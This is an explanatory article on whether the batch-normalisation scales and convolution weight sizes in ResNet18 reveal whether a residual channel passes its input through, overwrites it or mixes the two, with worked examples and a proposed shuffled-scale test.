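# What the size of batch-normalisation scales and convolution weights shows about a channel's function

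## What are a channel's scale and weights, and what does it mean to pass an input through?

A convolutional neural network is a program that sorts images into categories using a series of layers. Each layer takes in grids of numbers, called channels, and produces new ones. In a trained network, every channel has two kinds of learned numbers: the convolution weights that produce it, and a scale parameter, γ, that multiplies it during a step called batch normalisation. Anyone who has the network's file can read both without running the network on an image. Their size may seem to show what a channel does, and small numbers in particular may seem to mean that the channel lets its input through unchanged.

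ResNet18 is convenient for testing the idea because its design gives every input a route around the layers. It is the 18-layer member of a family of networks that He, Zhang and colleagues introduced in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015) and trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 categories. Researchers commonly study the copy that comes with torchvision, the image library of the PyTorch software. According to PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.models.resnet*, this copy has 11,689,512 parameters, and its top prediction on ImageNet is correct 69.8% of the time.

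### Convolution, filter, channel

A convolution works on one small patch of its input at a time. For example, a filter for a greyscale image might have nine weights in a 3×3 grid, with 1 down the left column, 0 down the middle and −1 down the right. The network multiplies each weight by the brightness of the pixel under it and adds up the nine products. Over a patch of even brightness, the positive and negative terms cancel, so the sum is 0. Over a patch with brightness 0.8 in the left column and 0.2 elsewhere, the sum is 3 × 0.8 − 3 × 0.2 = 1.8. The network slides the filter across the image and records the sum at each position, producing a new grid with high values wherever the image has a vertical edge that is lighter on the left. This grid is a channel, and its value at one position is a neuron.

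Deeper in the network the input has many channels, and the filter then has a separate 3×3 grid of weights for each of them. Bjorck, Gomes and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Batch Normalization*, write out the sum, which in slightly different letters is

output_c(x, y) = Σ_c′ Σ_x′,y′ K(c, c′, x′, y′) · input_c′(x + x′, y + y′)

where c is the channel the filter produces, c′ runs over the input channels, and x′ and y′ run from −1 to 1. With 128 input channels one filter has 128 × 9 = 1,152 weights.

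The filter magnitude is a single number that summarises the size of a filter's weights. One measure is the mean absolute value of the weights, which is 6/9, or about 0.67, for the edge filter above. Another is the norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights, which is √6, or about 2.45, for the same filter. The norm grows with the number of weights and the mean does not, so values of the two measures are not directly comparable.

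### Batch normalisation

Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, proposed a step that keeps the values inside a deep network in a steady range and so speeds up its training. In ResNet18 it follows every convolution. If x is a raw value from the convolution, the step turns it into

y = γ(x − μ)/√(σ² + ε) + β

Here μ is the channel's mean and σ² its variance, so subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation standardises x to mean 0 and variance 1. The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. The step then multiplies the standardised value by the scale γ and adds the shift β. Suppose a channel has mean 2 and standard deviation 4, with γ = 0.5 and β = 0.1. A raw value of 10 is two standard deviations above the mean, so the step returns 0.5 × 2 + 0.1 = 1.1.

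Training adjusts γ and β together with the convolution weights to reduce the network's error, whereas μ and σ² are measured from each batch. Each channel has one γ and one β, which apply at every position, and its μ and σ² are computed over all positions. With the batches of 256 images that He and colleagues used, a channel of 28 × 28 positions supplies 200,704 values for each estimate of its mean and variance.

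During training, μ and σ² come from the current batch, so a channel's value for one photograph depends a little on which other photographs share the batch. That would be undesirable after training, so the network switches to fixed values. PyTorch keeps running estimates of both quantities during training and uses those afterwards. Ioffe and Szegedy point out that once μ and σ² are fixed, the whole step reduces to multiplying x by one constant and adding another.

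Batch normalisation includes γ and β because standardising alone would narrow what a layer can represent. With these parameters, the layer can still recover the original values (neglecting ε) by setting γ to the channel's standard deviation and β to its mean. By default, PyTorch starts every γ at 1 and every β at 0, so differences in these values between channels in a saved model come from training.

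### Inside a ResNet18 block

Kaiming He and colleagues developed residual networks after finding that a plain 34-layer network did worse on ImageNet than a plain 18-layer one. It misclassified 28.54% of validation images, compared with 27.94%, and also did worse on the training images. In principle, the deeper network could copy the shallower one and have its extra layers pass their input through unchanged. To make this easier, they added the input x of a group of layers to the output F(x) of those layers, so that the group produces F(x) + x and its layers only have to learn the difference from the input. This reduced the 34-layer network's error to 25.03%.

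Such a group of layers with its bypass is a residual block. In ResNet18, the PyTorch code runs through each block in this order:

1. A 3×3 convolution computes new channels from the block's input.
2. Batch normalisation standardises, scales and shifts each of them.
3. A ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers by zero, acts on the result.
4. A second 3×3 convolution computes another set of channels.
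5. A second batch normalisation follows, with its own γ and β for each channel.
6. The network adds the bypassing input, channel by channel and position by position.
7. A second ReLU acts on the sum.

The block applies no ReLU between the second normalisation and the addition, so it can add negative values to its input. The γ in step 5 is the last multiplier before the addition, so it is the natural one to look at when judging how much the block adds to a channel.

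ResNet18 has eight blocks in four groups. Each block's name gives its group number and then its position within the group, counted from zero, so 1.0 is the first block and 4.1 is the last. The 18 layers are an initial convolution, two convolutions in each block, and a final classifying layer. Successive blocks add to a sequence of channel values called the residual stream.

| Blocks | Channels | Positions per channel | What happens to the bypassing input |
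|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, 1.1 | 64 | 56 × 56 | Unchanged in both |
| 2.0, 2.1 | 128 | 28 × 28 | Own convolution and normalisation in 2.0; unchanged in 2.1 |
| 3.0, 3.1 | 256 | 14 × 14 | Own convolution and normalisation in 3.0; unchanged in 3.1 |
| 4.0, 4.1 | 512 | 7 × 7 | Own convolution and normalisation in 4.0; unchanged in 4.1 |

In a simple block, the bypass carries the input to the addition unchanged. Blocks 2.0, 3.0 and 4.0 are downsample blocks, which double the number of channels and halve the height and width. Their input and output have different shapes, so the bypass has its own 1×1 convolution and batch normalisation. A 1×1 convolution combines all the input channels at each position. Channel 7 on the bypass of block 2.0 is therefore a mixture of the 64 channels from block 1.1 and has no special connection to channel 7 of that block. "Passing the input through" is literally possible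 only in a simple block. In a downsample block, it can only mean that the output follows the bypass's transformed version of the input.

### Skip, overwrite and mix

Longon (2024), in *Interpreting the Residual Stream of ResNet18*, gives names to what can happen at the addition. For one channel of one block, I is the value arriving by the bypass, B is the value from the block's second batch normalisation, and O is the output:

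O = ReLU(I + B)

In a downsample block, I is the value after the bypass's own convolution and normalisation. A channel skips if its output mainly follows the feature that drives I. It overwrites if its output mainly follows the feature that drives B, and it mixes if it responds to both features, like a logical "or". Longon treats these three categories as regions of a continuous spectrum.

To place a channel on that spectrum one has to know which features drive I and B. Feature visualisation is a way of finding out. As Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, describe it, the procedure starts from random noise and alters the image step by step to raise the activity of a chosen unit. The unit may be a single neuron or a whole channel. Longon uses the neuron at the centre of each channel. The images that result are the preferred images of I and of B, and the mix ratio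 M compares the output's response to them:

M = O(preferred image of I) / O(preferred image of B)

A high M indicates skipping, a low M indicates overwriting, and an M near 1 indicates a mixture of the two. Some invented numbers show how each case can arise.

| Channel | I + B = O for the input's preferred image | I + B = O for the block's preferred image | M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip | 6 + 0.2 = 6.2 | 0.5 + 1.5 = 2 | 3.1 |
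| Overwrite | 6 − 5 = 1 | 0 + 8 = 8 | 0.125 |
| Mix | 5 + 0 = 5 | 0.5 + 4.5 = 5 | 1 |

In the overwriting channel, a negative B cancels most of the incoming value. The bypass cannot be turned off, so a block can displace an input only by subtracting from it, as here, or by adding a much larger value when the block's own feature is present.

A neuron that responds strongly to an optimised image may behave less cleanly on natural images. The optimisation also involves chance, so a second run can give somewhat different values. The study covers the seven blocks from 1.1 to 4.1. It leaves out block 1.0 because that block's input comes from a pooling layer, which keeps only the largest value in each neighbourhood, and there the procedure often finds no direction in which to improve the image.

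### What a magnitude might show

Computing M requires optimising two images for every channel and running the network on both. The eight blocks end in a total of 1,920 channels, and each channel's scale parameter, γ, can be read from the file without images or computation. How much do these scales and the filter magnitudes show about a channel's behaviour?

There is some reason to expect a channel that passes its input through to have a smaller scale and weights. Kaiming He and colleagues argued that where passing the input along is the best thing to do, training can drive the weights of the bypassed layers towards zero. The PyTorch code has an option, off by default, that starts the last γ of every block at zero so that each block begins training as a plain pass-through. Longon found smaller weights in channels with higher mix ratios in three of the simple blocks.

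This kind of evidence is usually a Spearman correlation, which measures how well two rankings agree. It runs from −1, when one ranking is the exact reverse of the other, to 1, when they are identical. Suppose four channels have scales 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 and mix ratios 3, 2, 0.9 and 1.2. The order of the mix ratios is almost the reverse of the order of the scales, and the correlation is −0.8. If the first mix ratio were 30 instead of 3, the correlation would be the same because it depends only on order. This is useful for a ratio that can become very large, but it also means that we can't use a strong correlation to set a threshold below which a channel can be assumed to skip.

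A magnitude might also indicate how much the network's performance depends on the channel, which is a separate question from the channel's function. The standard test is ablation, which replaces the channel's activity with zero, or with its average over many images, and measures the resulting change in the network's loss (the error score that training reduces). This change is the channel's importance. Function and importance can vary independently. A channel that skips may carry a feature on which hundreds of categories depend, or something that no later layer uses.

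The effect of an ablation also depends on which value the researcher removes. In a skipping channel, removing B should change little, because the output follows I. Removing O takes away everything the channel has carried from earlier blocks, and may do a lot of harm. In *Training BatchNorm and Only BatchNorm*, Frankle, Schwab and Morcos (2020) ablated features by setting small γ values to zero. They note that the output at the end of a residual block may still be non-zero afterwards because of the bypass. So a small γ there could mean that the block's contribution is dispensable even though the channel is essential.

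An experiment on the same network shows the care needed to separate a channel's function from its importance. In *Naturally Computed Scale Invariance in the Residual Stream of ResNet18*, Longon (2025) identified channels that respond to one feature at two sizes, 23 of them in block 2.1 and 46 in block 3.1, and tested whether they help the network recognise enlarged objects. Longon replaced each channel's output with its mean and compared the damage with that from ablating equally many other channels, chosen at random. Because the selected channels might matter more for recognising objects of any size, Longon kept only random sets in block 2.1 that did more damage than the selected channels on normal-sized images. Such sets were rare in block 3.1, so there Longon also accepted sets that left accuracy up to 1% higher than ablating the selected channels did. With enlarged images, the selected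 channels' share of the damage rose in both blocks. The effect was small but appeared at all five enlargements tested.

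## What does each magnitude control mathematically?

The scale parameter γ sets how much a channel varies after normalisation. The size of the convolution weights has almost no direct effect, because normalisation divides it out. Whether a channel mainly follows its bypass or its block also depends on how much the incoming value varies, which neither magnitude measures.

### The scale as a standard deviation

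Batch normalisation standardises each channel to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, if we leave out the tiny constant ε. Multiplying by γ then multiplies the standard deviation by |γ|, and adding β moves the mean from 0 to β. The result y therefore has

mean(y) = β

standard deviation(y) = |γ|

A negative γ inverts the channel without changing its spread, so the spread depends on the absolute value of γ. In their paper on *PruneNet*, a method for removing channels from a network, Khetan and Karnin (2020) likewise write that γ² controls a channel's variance and β is its mean.

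In a block's last normalisation, |γ| is therefore the standard deviation of B, the value that the block adds to the bypass, and β is B's average. With γ = 0.2 and β = −0.1, the block adds −0.1 on average and usually between −0.5 and 0.3, which is within two standard deviations of that average.

These values hold for the data used to compute μ and σ. In a saved network, |γ| is therefore approximately the standard deviation of the channel's output over the training images. On other images, the raw values may have a different standard deviation s, and the output's standard deviation is then |γ| × s/σ. If blurring the photographs halves the raw standard deviation, the output of a channel with γ = 0.4 has a standard deviation of 0.2.

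Batch normalisation also computes its mean and variance over all positions of a channel together. Khetan and Karnin point out that the values at individual positions need not have mean 0 and variance 1 before scaling. The neuron at the centre of the channel, which Longon used to measure skipping, may therefore have a standard deviation above or below |γ|, for instance because photographs tend to have their subject in the middle.

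γ also doesn't limit how large a single value can be. Suppose a filter detects a rare pattern, so that its raw value is 1 at 1% of positions and 0 everywhere else. The mean is 0.01 and the standard deviation is about 0.1, so the standardised value is about 10 higher where the pattern appears. With γ = 0.2, the block's contribution is about 2 higher there, which is ten times the contribution's standard deviation of 0.2. This matters for the mix ratio M because a block's preferred image is one that produces such extreme values in the block, and a channel with a small γ could still respond strongly to that image.

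### Why the size of a filter cancels

A convolution only multiplies and adds. Multiplying all the weights of a filter by a positive number k therefore multiplies every raw value by k, and with it the mean and the standard deviation. The k disappears in the division:

(kx − kμ)/(kσ) = (x − μ)/σ

For example, suppose an edge filter's raw values have mean 0 and standard deviation 0.6, and its value at some position is 1.8. The standardised value is 3. Multiplying the filter's weights by ten makes both their mean absolute value and their norm ten times as large. The raw value becomes 18 and the standard deviation becomes 6, so the standardised value is still 3 and the rest of the network receives the same input.

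Ioffe and Szegedy noted this property when they introduced batch normalisation, and saw it as an advantage because it makes training less sensitive to the scale of the weights. The rule holds only for positive k, because a negative k would reverse the sign of the output. *Rotational Equilibrium* (2023), a study of how the shrinking of weights during training affects learning, states the rule with this restriction.

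Batch normalisation cancels the size of each filter separately, because each channel has its own mean and standard deviation. Two channels in the same layer can therefore have filters of very different sizes and still have normalised outputs that vary by exactly the same amount. Van Laarhoven (2017), in *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization*, points out that layer normalisation, which standardises across all the channels of a layer, only cancels a factor that applies to the whole layer.

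The ε term creates a small exception. The layer divides by √(σ² + ε), so when the weights shrink so far that σ² approaches ε, the division no longer fully makes up for the shrinkage. If ε = 0.00001 and a filter's raw outputs have variance 1, dividing the weights by 100 reduces the spread of the normalised output by about 5%, and dividing them by 1,000 reduces it by about 70%. The size of a filter's weights therefore weakens the channel only when they are extremely close to zero.

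The cancellation also requires the layer's statistics to change with the weights. In a saved network μ and σ are fixed, so doubling a filter's weights and changing nothing else doubles the variation of that channel. Keeping the output unchanged would also require doubling the stored mean and quadrupling the stored variance. The cancellation therefore holds when comparing filters as training left them, each with its own statistics. A filter's magnitude may still correlate with its function because, as van Laarhoven shows, it affects the gradients used in training.

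### The scale inside the block

Each ResNet18 block has another normalisation after its first convolution, and the γ values there have a less direct effect. They set the spread of the block's inner channels, which pass through a ReLU and then through the second convolution. Khetan and Karnin estimate how much an inner channel i contributes to the variance of a raw output channel j as

γᵢ² × ‖W(i, j)‖²

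where ‖W(i, j)‖ is the norm of the weights that connect the two. The estimate ignores the ReLU and treats the inner channels as uncorrelated. An inner channel with γ = 0.5 and a connecting norm of 0.2 contributes 0.01, and so does one with γ = 0.1 and a norm of 1. A small inner scale can thus go with large outgoing weights, and size can move from one to the other without changing what the network computes.

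The second normalisation then divides by the standard deviation of the total. If the contributions to a raw channel's variance add up to 0.1, an inner channel that contributes 0.01 accounts for a tenth of it, whatever the final γ is. The inner scales and the second convolution's weights determine which patterns the block adds to a channel, and the last γ sets how much those patterns make the channel vary.

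### Folded weights

After training, a convolution and the normalisation that follows it amount to a single convolution with different weights. Engineers often merge the two to make a network run faster. *Quantization and Training of Neural Networks for Efficient Integer-Arithmetic-Only Inference* (2017) gives the merged, or folded, weight as

w_fold = γw/√(σ² + ε)

The merged filter also needs a constant. For a convolution with no constant of its own, *Integer Quantization for Deep Learning Inference* (2020) gives this as β − γμ/√(σ² + ε).

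Folded weights seem like a better measure than either γ or the raw weights, since they are the numbers that actually multiply the input. They do remove the arbitrary size of the filter: multiplying w by k also multiplies σ by k, so w_fold stays the same. But their size still isn't the spread of the channel. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *New Interpretations of Normalization Methods in Deep Learning*, write the folded weights in a form that shows why:

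W_fold = γW/√(WΣWᵀ)

Here W is the filter written as a row of weights, Wᵀ is the same weights as a column, and Σ is a table of how the filter's inputs vary together. The denominator is the standard deviation of the raw output. It depends on the pattern of the weights as well as their size, because the inputs vary much more along some patterns than others.

Suppose two filters look at the same pair of neighbouring pixels. One adds the pixels, with weights 1 and 1, and the other subtracts them, with weights 1 and −1. Each pixel has variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9, since neighbouring pixels tend to be alike.

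| Filter | Raw norm | Raw standard deviation | γ | Folded norm | Standard deviation after normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum (1, 1) | 1.41 | 1.95 | 0.4 | 0.29 | 0.4 |
| Difference (1, −1) | 1.41 | 0.45 | 0.4 | 1.26 | 0.4 |

The folded norm of the difference filter is more than four times as large, although both channels vary by the same amount. Neighbouring pixels usually differ little, so the network has to multiply the difference by more to reach the same spread. Large folded weights may therefore mean only that a filter detects something that varies little in its input. γ is a better measure than the folded norm of how much a block adds to a channel.

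### Adding the block to its bypass

The effect of what a block adds depends on what is already there. For one channel, the variance of the sum of the bypass's value I and the block's value B, before the final ReLU, is

Var(I + B) = Var(I) + Var(B) + 2Cov(I, B) = Var(I) + γ² + 2Cov(I, B)

The covariance, Cov(I, B), is positive if I and B tend to be high together and negative if one tends to be high when the other is low. If it is zero, the variance of the sum is the variance of the bypass plus the variance of the block. In that case, the block's share of the variance is r²/(1 + r²), where r, the relative scale, is |γ| divided by the standard deviation of I.

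| Channel | Standard deviation of I | γ | Relative scale | Variance of I + B | Block's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.1 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05 | 80% |
| Second | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.00 + 0.16 = 1.16 | 14% |

The second channel has twice the γ of the first, yet it passes far more of its input through. Ranking the two by γ alone would get their behaviour the wrong way round. Such a ranking would be reliable only if all the channels had inputs with about the same spread.

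In a simple block, the file does not contain that spread, because the input comes from the previous block's final ReLU with no normalisation in between to record its variance. Measuring it requires running the network on a sample of images. This takes much less computation than optimising preferred images for every channel, but it means that one cannot get the relative scale, unlike γ, from the file alone.

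The final ReLU replaces negative sums with zero, so the channel's output also depends on the means of I and B. If I + B has a mean of −1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the sum must be three standard deviations above its mean to reach zero. The output is then almost always zero, regardless of how the variance is divided between the bypass and the block.

### Correlation between the block and its input

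The block computes B from the same input channels that supply I, so the two may well be correlated. If the standard deviation of I and the scale γ are both 0.4, the relative scale is 1 and the variance of I + B is 0.32 × (1 + ρ), where ρ is the correlation between I and B.

| Correlation ρ | Variance of I + B | Average rise in I + B when I rises by 0.4 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0 | Erasure |
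| 0 | 0.32 | 0.4 | Mixture |
| +1 | 0.64 | 0.8 | Amplification |

Three channels can have the same γ and the same relative scale but differ in the correlation between B and I. With a correlation of −1, B falls by exactly as much as I rises, so their sum is constant and the channel carries no information about the input. With a correlation of 0, the sum contains equal amounts of two unrelated signals. With a correlation of +1, the block doubles every deviation of the input from its mean, so the output follows the input perfectly even though half of the output's variation comes from the block.

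When the relative scale r is small, correlation makes less difference. If I rises by 1, the sum rises on average by 1 + ρr. With r = 0.4 this lies between 0.6 and 1.4, so the block can weaken or strengthen the input's signal but cannot remove it. The variance formula also implies that, for r below 1, the correlation between I and I + B is at least √(1 − r²), which is 0.92 for r = 0.4 and 0.995 for r = 0.1. There is no such guarantee once r reaches 1.

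So a small relative scale is good evidence that the sum follows the input over ordinary images, though there can be rare exceptions. For example, a block that responds to 1% of positions can displace the input there while adding little to the overall variance. A large relative scale is compatible with erasure, mixture or amplification.

### Two scales in a downsample block

In the downsample blocks, the bypass ends in a batch normalisation too. The standard deviation of I is therefore the absolute value of the bypass's own scale, which can be called γ_bypass, and the relative scale is simply

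r = |γ|/|γ_bypass|

and both numbers are in the file. For instance, if γ is 0.3 and γ_bypass is 0.15, the relative scale is 2 and the block supplies 80% of the variance when the two are uncorrelated. The correlation still has to come from running the network.

A small relative scale here shows only that the output follows the bypass's transformed version of the input.

### Depth and the size of the stream

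The spread of the input can also change systematically from one block to the next. De and Smith (2020), in *Batch Normalization Biases Residual Blocks Towards the Identity Function in Deep Networks*, worked out how this happens at initialisation, when the weights are random, every γ is 1 and every β is 0. They wanted to explain why batch normalisation makes it possible to train residual networks with hundreds of layers.

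The analysis uses a slightly different block from ResNet18's. Normalisation comes first, then a ReLU and a convolution, and nothing follows the addition. Because each block normalises its input, the value it adds has a variance of about 1, however large the input was. The random weights make this value uncorrelated with the bypass, so the variances add. If the first block's input has variance 1, the second's has variance 2, and the input to block ℓ has variance ℓ. Block ℓ therefore supplies a fraction 1/(ℓ + 1) of its output's variance.

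| Block | Variance of input | Relative scale | Block's share of output variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 4 | 0.5 | 20% |
| 9 | 9 | 0.33 | 10% |
| 99 | 99 | 0.10 | 1% |

Every block in the table has the same γ and adds the same amount, but later blocks change their input proportionally less. So most blocks in a very deep network begin training close to the identity function, which returns its input unchanged. Without normalisation, a block's contribution would be as large as its input, so the variance would double at every block, and each block would account for half of its output's variance at any depth.

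De and Smith checked the prediction by measuring untrained networks. In a simplified network without ReLUs, the variance on the bypass was approximately equal to the block's number, as predicted. In a convolutional network with ReLUs, given CIFAR-10 photographs, the variance also grew in proportion to depth, though slightly more slowly.

They also tested whether the reduced contribution makes deep networks trainable. They removed batch normalisation and put a single learnable multiplier at the end of each block, where it acts much like the last γ in ResNet18. When the multiplier started at 0, a 1,000-layer network reached 94.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, close to the 94.6% of the same network with batch normalisation. When it started at 1, networks with 100 and 1,000 layers did not train, but a 16-layer network still reached 93.0%. This is strong evidence that the size of a block's contribution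 relative to its input matters early in the training of deep networks, though it evidently matters much less at a depth close to ResNet18's.

The result may not apply directly to ResNet18 for two other reasons. First, its stream has little room to grow, because each downsample block normalises the bypass again and only one simple block follows before the next downsample block. Second, De and Smith note that the original residual design, which ResNet18 shares, has no pure identity path, because a ReLU acts on the sum at the end of every block.

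By a rough calculation, block 2.1 supplies about 60% of the variance before its own ReLU at PyTorch's default initialisation, whereas the second block would supply a third in the network that De and Smith analysed. The two summands in block 2.0 each have variance 1, so their sum has variance 2 if they are uncorrelated. If the sum also has a bell-shaped distribution, the ReLU reduces its variance to about 0.68, and block 2.1 then adds a value with variance 1. Training changes each γ separately, so neither figure predicts the second block's share in a trained channel.

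## Do channels with smaller weights let their input skip in ResNet18?

In three of ResNet18's blocks, channels with smaller weights do let their input skip, on the measure that Longon used in 2024. Channels with a higher mix ratio M, whose output follows the input's feature more closely, have a smaller last scale γ and smaller weights in the block's second convolution. Because γ helps determine M, some negative correlation between them would appear even with the scales in random order, which weakens the evidence from γ. The finding for the convolution weights doesn't have this problem, because normalisation cancels the size of a filter, but this also makes it harder to explain.

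### How the study measured skipping

Longon computed M for all 1,856 channels in blocks 1.1 to 4.1, using one image optimised for I, the value on the bypass, and one for B, the value that the block adds. Image optimisation usually includes jitter, a random shift of a few pixels at each step. Jitter makes the finished image easier to interpret, but images made with a lot of it often failed to excite the centre neuron strongly. Longon therefore used no jitter in blocks 1.1 and 2.0, a setting of 4 for B in block 2.1 and for all of block 3.0, and the usual setting of 16 from there on. The input to block 2.1 is the output of block 2.0, so in block 2.1 the image for I had no jitter while the image for B had a setting of 4. In block 3.1 the settings were 4 for I and 16 for B. An image made with less jitter fits its neuron more closely, so the difference probably raises M a little throughout both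 blocks. This matters more for deciding whether a channel counts as a skip or a mix than for ranking the channels within a block.

M has no upper limit, because the output for the block's image can be close to zero. Longon capped M at 5 and also assigned 5 to channels in which the block's value is negative. This value is presumably the block's response to its own preferred image, since negative responses to the input's image are common among the channels that the study classes as overwriting. If even the block's preferred image leaves B below zero, the block never adds its feature to the centre of the channel, so it is reasonable to call the channel a skip.

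### How skipping varies between blocks

The mix ratios differ a great deal from block to block.

| Block | Type | Channels | Mix ratios | Included in the weight analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | Simple | 64 | Less skewed | Yes |
| 2.0 | Downsample | 128 | Mostly overwrite | No |
| 2.1 | Simple | 128 | Less skewed | Yes |
| 3.0 | Downsample | 256 | Mostly overwrite | No |
| 3.1 | Simple | 256 | Less skewed | Yes |
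| 4.0 | Downsample | 512 | Mostly overwrite | No |
| 4.1 | Simple | 512 | All below 0.25 | No |

Block 4.1 differs from the other simple blocks. In all 512 of its channels, the input's preferred image produces less than a quarter of the output that the block's preferred image does. Longon found that nearly all of these ratios are above zero, so the input's feature still produces some output.

The study leaves the skew of the downsample blocks unexplained. George Ogden's blog post *Residual Streams* independently describes something similar in networks of this family, where the block's contribution dominates that of the bypass when the number of channels changes. Ogden also removed progressively more blocks from the start or end of trained networks, and accuracy changed sharply whenever a downsample block was removed. This result concerns the importance of whole blocks, though, and a block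 can be important without displacing its input. A more direct check would be easy, because the file gives the relative scale |γ|/|γ_bypass| for all 896 channels of the downsample blocks. If it were well above 1 in most of them, that would be a simple explanation for the skew.

A low M also doesn't have to mean that the block has erased anything. Here are two invented channels with the same ratio:

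| Channel | I + B = O for the input's image | I + B = O for the block's image | M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancelled input | 4 − 3 = 1 | 0 + 5 = 5 | 0.2 |
| Intact input | 4 + 0 = 4 | 0 + 20 = 20 | 0.2 |

When the input is intact, later layers receive its feature at full strength, and M is low only because the block's own feature can drive the channel much higher. This may be common in block 4.1, because features become more specific with depth, and a filter that responds to a rare pattern has a very high peak compared with its standard deviation. Ogden counted outliers (unusually large activations) and found far fewer in the early blocks of the image networks than in the late ones, where channels respond to things like dog ears or goldfish.

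For each block, Longon also shows the preferred images of the three channels with M closest to 1. In block 4.1, even these channels have an M below 0.25, but the features of the input and the block have largely converged, which Longon suggests makes the input's features redundant. "Overwriting" in such channels may mean replacing a feature with a stronger response to much the same thing.

### Smaller weights in skipping channels

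Longon hypothesised that skipping channels have small weights relative to the rest of their layer. He tested this by comparing each channel's M with the absolute value of γ in the block's second normalisation and with the mean absolute weight of the filter in the second convolution. All filters in one convolution have the same number of weights, so their means are comparable.

The analysis covers the 448 channels in blocks 1.1, 2.1 and 3.1. In all three blocks, both magnitudes are significantly smaller in channels with a higher M. Longon concludes that low weights seem to suppress a block's output in ResNet18, so that the input passes through almost unchanged.

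Such a relation can be statistically significant but weak. At the usual 5% level, a Spearman correlation of about −0.25 is significant among 64 channels, about −0.17 among 128 and about −0.12 among 256. With a correlation of −0.12, knowing a channel's γ hardly helps to predict its rank by M.

The significance test also treats the channels as independent observations, although one training run produced all of them. It can show that the pattern in this copy of ResNet18 is unlikely to be a coincidence, but not that a copy trained from different random starting weights would have the same pattern. Repeating the analysis on several copies would show whether it does. Longon encourages others to look for the spectrum of skipping and overwriting in other residual networks and in vision transformers, a different family of image models.

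The study omits the downsample blocks and block 4.1 because nearly all their channels overwrite. Omitting them from a plot is understandable, since their points would lie in a narrow strip, but a rank correlation does not need widely spread values. The 512 channels of block 4.1 can still be ranked within their range of 0 to 0.25, and it would be useful to know whether the channels at the top of that range also have the smallest scales. The weight finding therefore covers about a quarter of the channels for which Longon computed M, all in the blocks where skipping is most common.

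### The mix ratio contains the scale

The block's value B is γ times a standardised value, plus β. Since B is part of the output for both images, γ appears in both halves of the mix ratio:

M = (a + γu + β)/(b + γv + β)

Here a and b are the input's responses to its own preferred image and to the block's preferred image, and u and v are the block's standardised responses to the same two images. The formula leaves out the final ReLU, which has no effect when both sums are positive.

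Take a channel with a = 4, b = 0.5, u = −2, v = 10 and β = 0. The input's image drives the block two standard deviations below its mean, and the block's own image drives it ten above. Changing γ and nothing else gives the following ratios:

| γ | Output for the input's image | Output for the block's image | M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 3.96 | 0.7 | 5.66, capped at 5 |
| 0.1 | 3.8 | 1.5 | 2.53 |
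| 0.2 | 3.6 | 2.5 | 1.44 |
| 0.4 | 3.2 | 4.5 | 0.71 |
| 0.8 | 2.4 | 8.5 | 0.28 |

The same channel moves from one end of the spectrum nearly to the other, although its filter, its bypass and its two preferred images are the same in every row. The preferred images stay the same because multiplying B by a positive number doesn't change which image makes B highest.

The direction of the effect doesn't depend on the particular numbers. With β = 0, M falls as γ rises whenever av is greater than bu. If the optimisation worked, a is greater than b, because a is the input's response to the image that suits it best, and v is greater than u for the same reason. In a simple block the input has passed through a ReLU, so b cannot be negative. It follows that av is always the larger product. (If γ is negative, the block's preferred image is one that drives the standardised value far below zero, and the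 same argument holds for the absolute value of γ.)

The rule for negative blocks strengthens the dependence. If β is −3 in the channel above and γ is 0.2, the block's best response is 0.2 × 10 − 3 = −1, so the rule assigns the channel an M of 5 and it counts as one of the strongest skips. If γ is 0.4, the best response is +1, the outputs for the two images are 0.2 and 1.5, and M is 0.13. For a given negative β, a channel with a smaller γ is more likely to receive the highest possible ratio.

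The cap itself does less harm, because it leaves the order of all the lower ratios unchanged. Its main drawback is that all the channels at 5 tie for first place, so the analysis cannot show whether a smaller scale still goes with more skipping among the channels that skip most.

Turning γ down does make a channel skip more, so the built-in dependence doesn't make the finding false. But it does weaken inferences from the correlation to claims about training, such as that training tends to give small scales to the channels whose inputs are worth preserving. The same correlation could arise if the γ values learned in training were unrelated to what was on the bypass.

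The correlation wasn't guaranteed, though. Suppose channels with larger scales also had proportionally larger inputs, so that a was always 20γ and b was always 2.5γ. With u = −2 and v = 10 as before, M would be (20γ − 2γ)/(2.5γ + 10γ) = 1.44 for every γ. The correlation Longon found therefore shows that, in these three blocks, differences in the size of the input don't fully offset differences in the scale. This is useful for a reader who has only the network's file and can't measure the input.

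The formula for M doesn't include the filter magnitude, so the correlation between the two must come from something else. Channels with small filter weights may also tend to have small scales γ, in which case the filter result might largely repeat the result for γ. Comparing filter magnitudes only among channels with similar values of γ could separate the two effects.

### A baseline with shuffled scales

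What is missing is an estimate of how much correlation the formula produces on its own. The following test is a proposal, and neither Longon's study nor any later one appears to have carried it out. For each of the three blocks:

1. Record every channel's γ and β, the input's responses a and b, and the block's responses to the two preferred images.
2. Subtract β from each of the block's responses and divide by γ, which gives the standardised responses u and v.
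3. Shuffle the absolute values of γ among the channels of the block, leaving each channel's sign and β in place.
4. Recompute M for every channel from the formula, with the same ReLU, the same cap and the same rule for negative blocks.
5. Compute the Spearman correlation between the shuffled scales and the new ratios.
6. Repeat the shuffle a thousand times and compare the real correlation with the resulting range.

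The test needs no new images, because the preferred image of B stays the same when its scale changes. Four invented channels, all with β = 0, show how it works:

| Channel | Input's responses a, b | Block's standardised responses u, v | Real γ | Real M | Shuffled γ | New M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 0.5 | −2, 10 | 0.1 | 2.53 | 0.8 | 0.28 |
| B | 2, 0.5 | 0, 8 | 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.4 | 0.54 |
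| C | 6, 1 | −1, 10 | 0.4 | 1.12 | 0.1 | 2.95 |
| D | 3, 0 | 1, 6 | 0.8 | 0.79 | 0.2 | 2.67 |

The real correlation between γ and M is −0.8, but this shuffle produces a stronger one, −1. In this small example, the real pairing of scales with channels does not strengthen the correlation.

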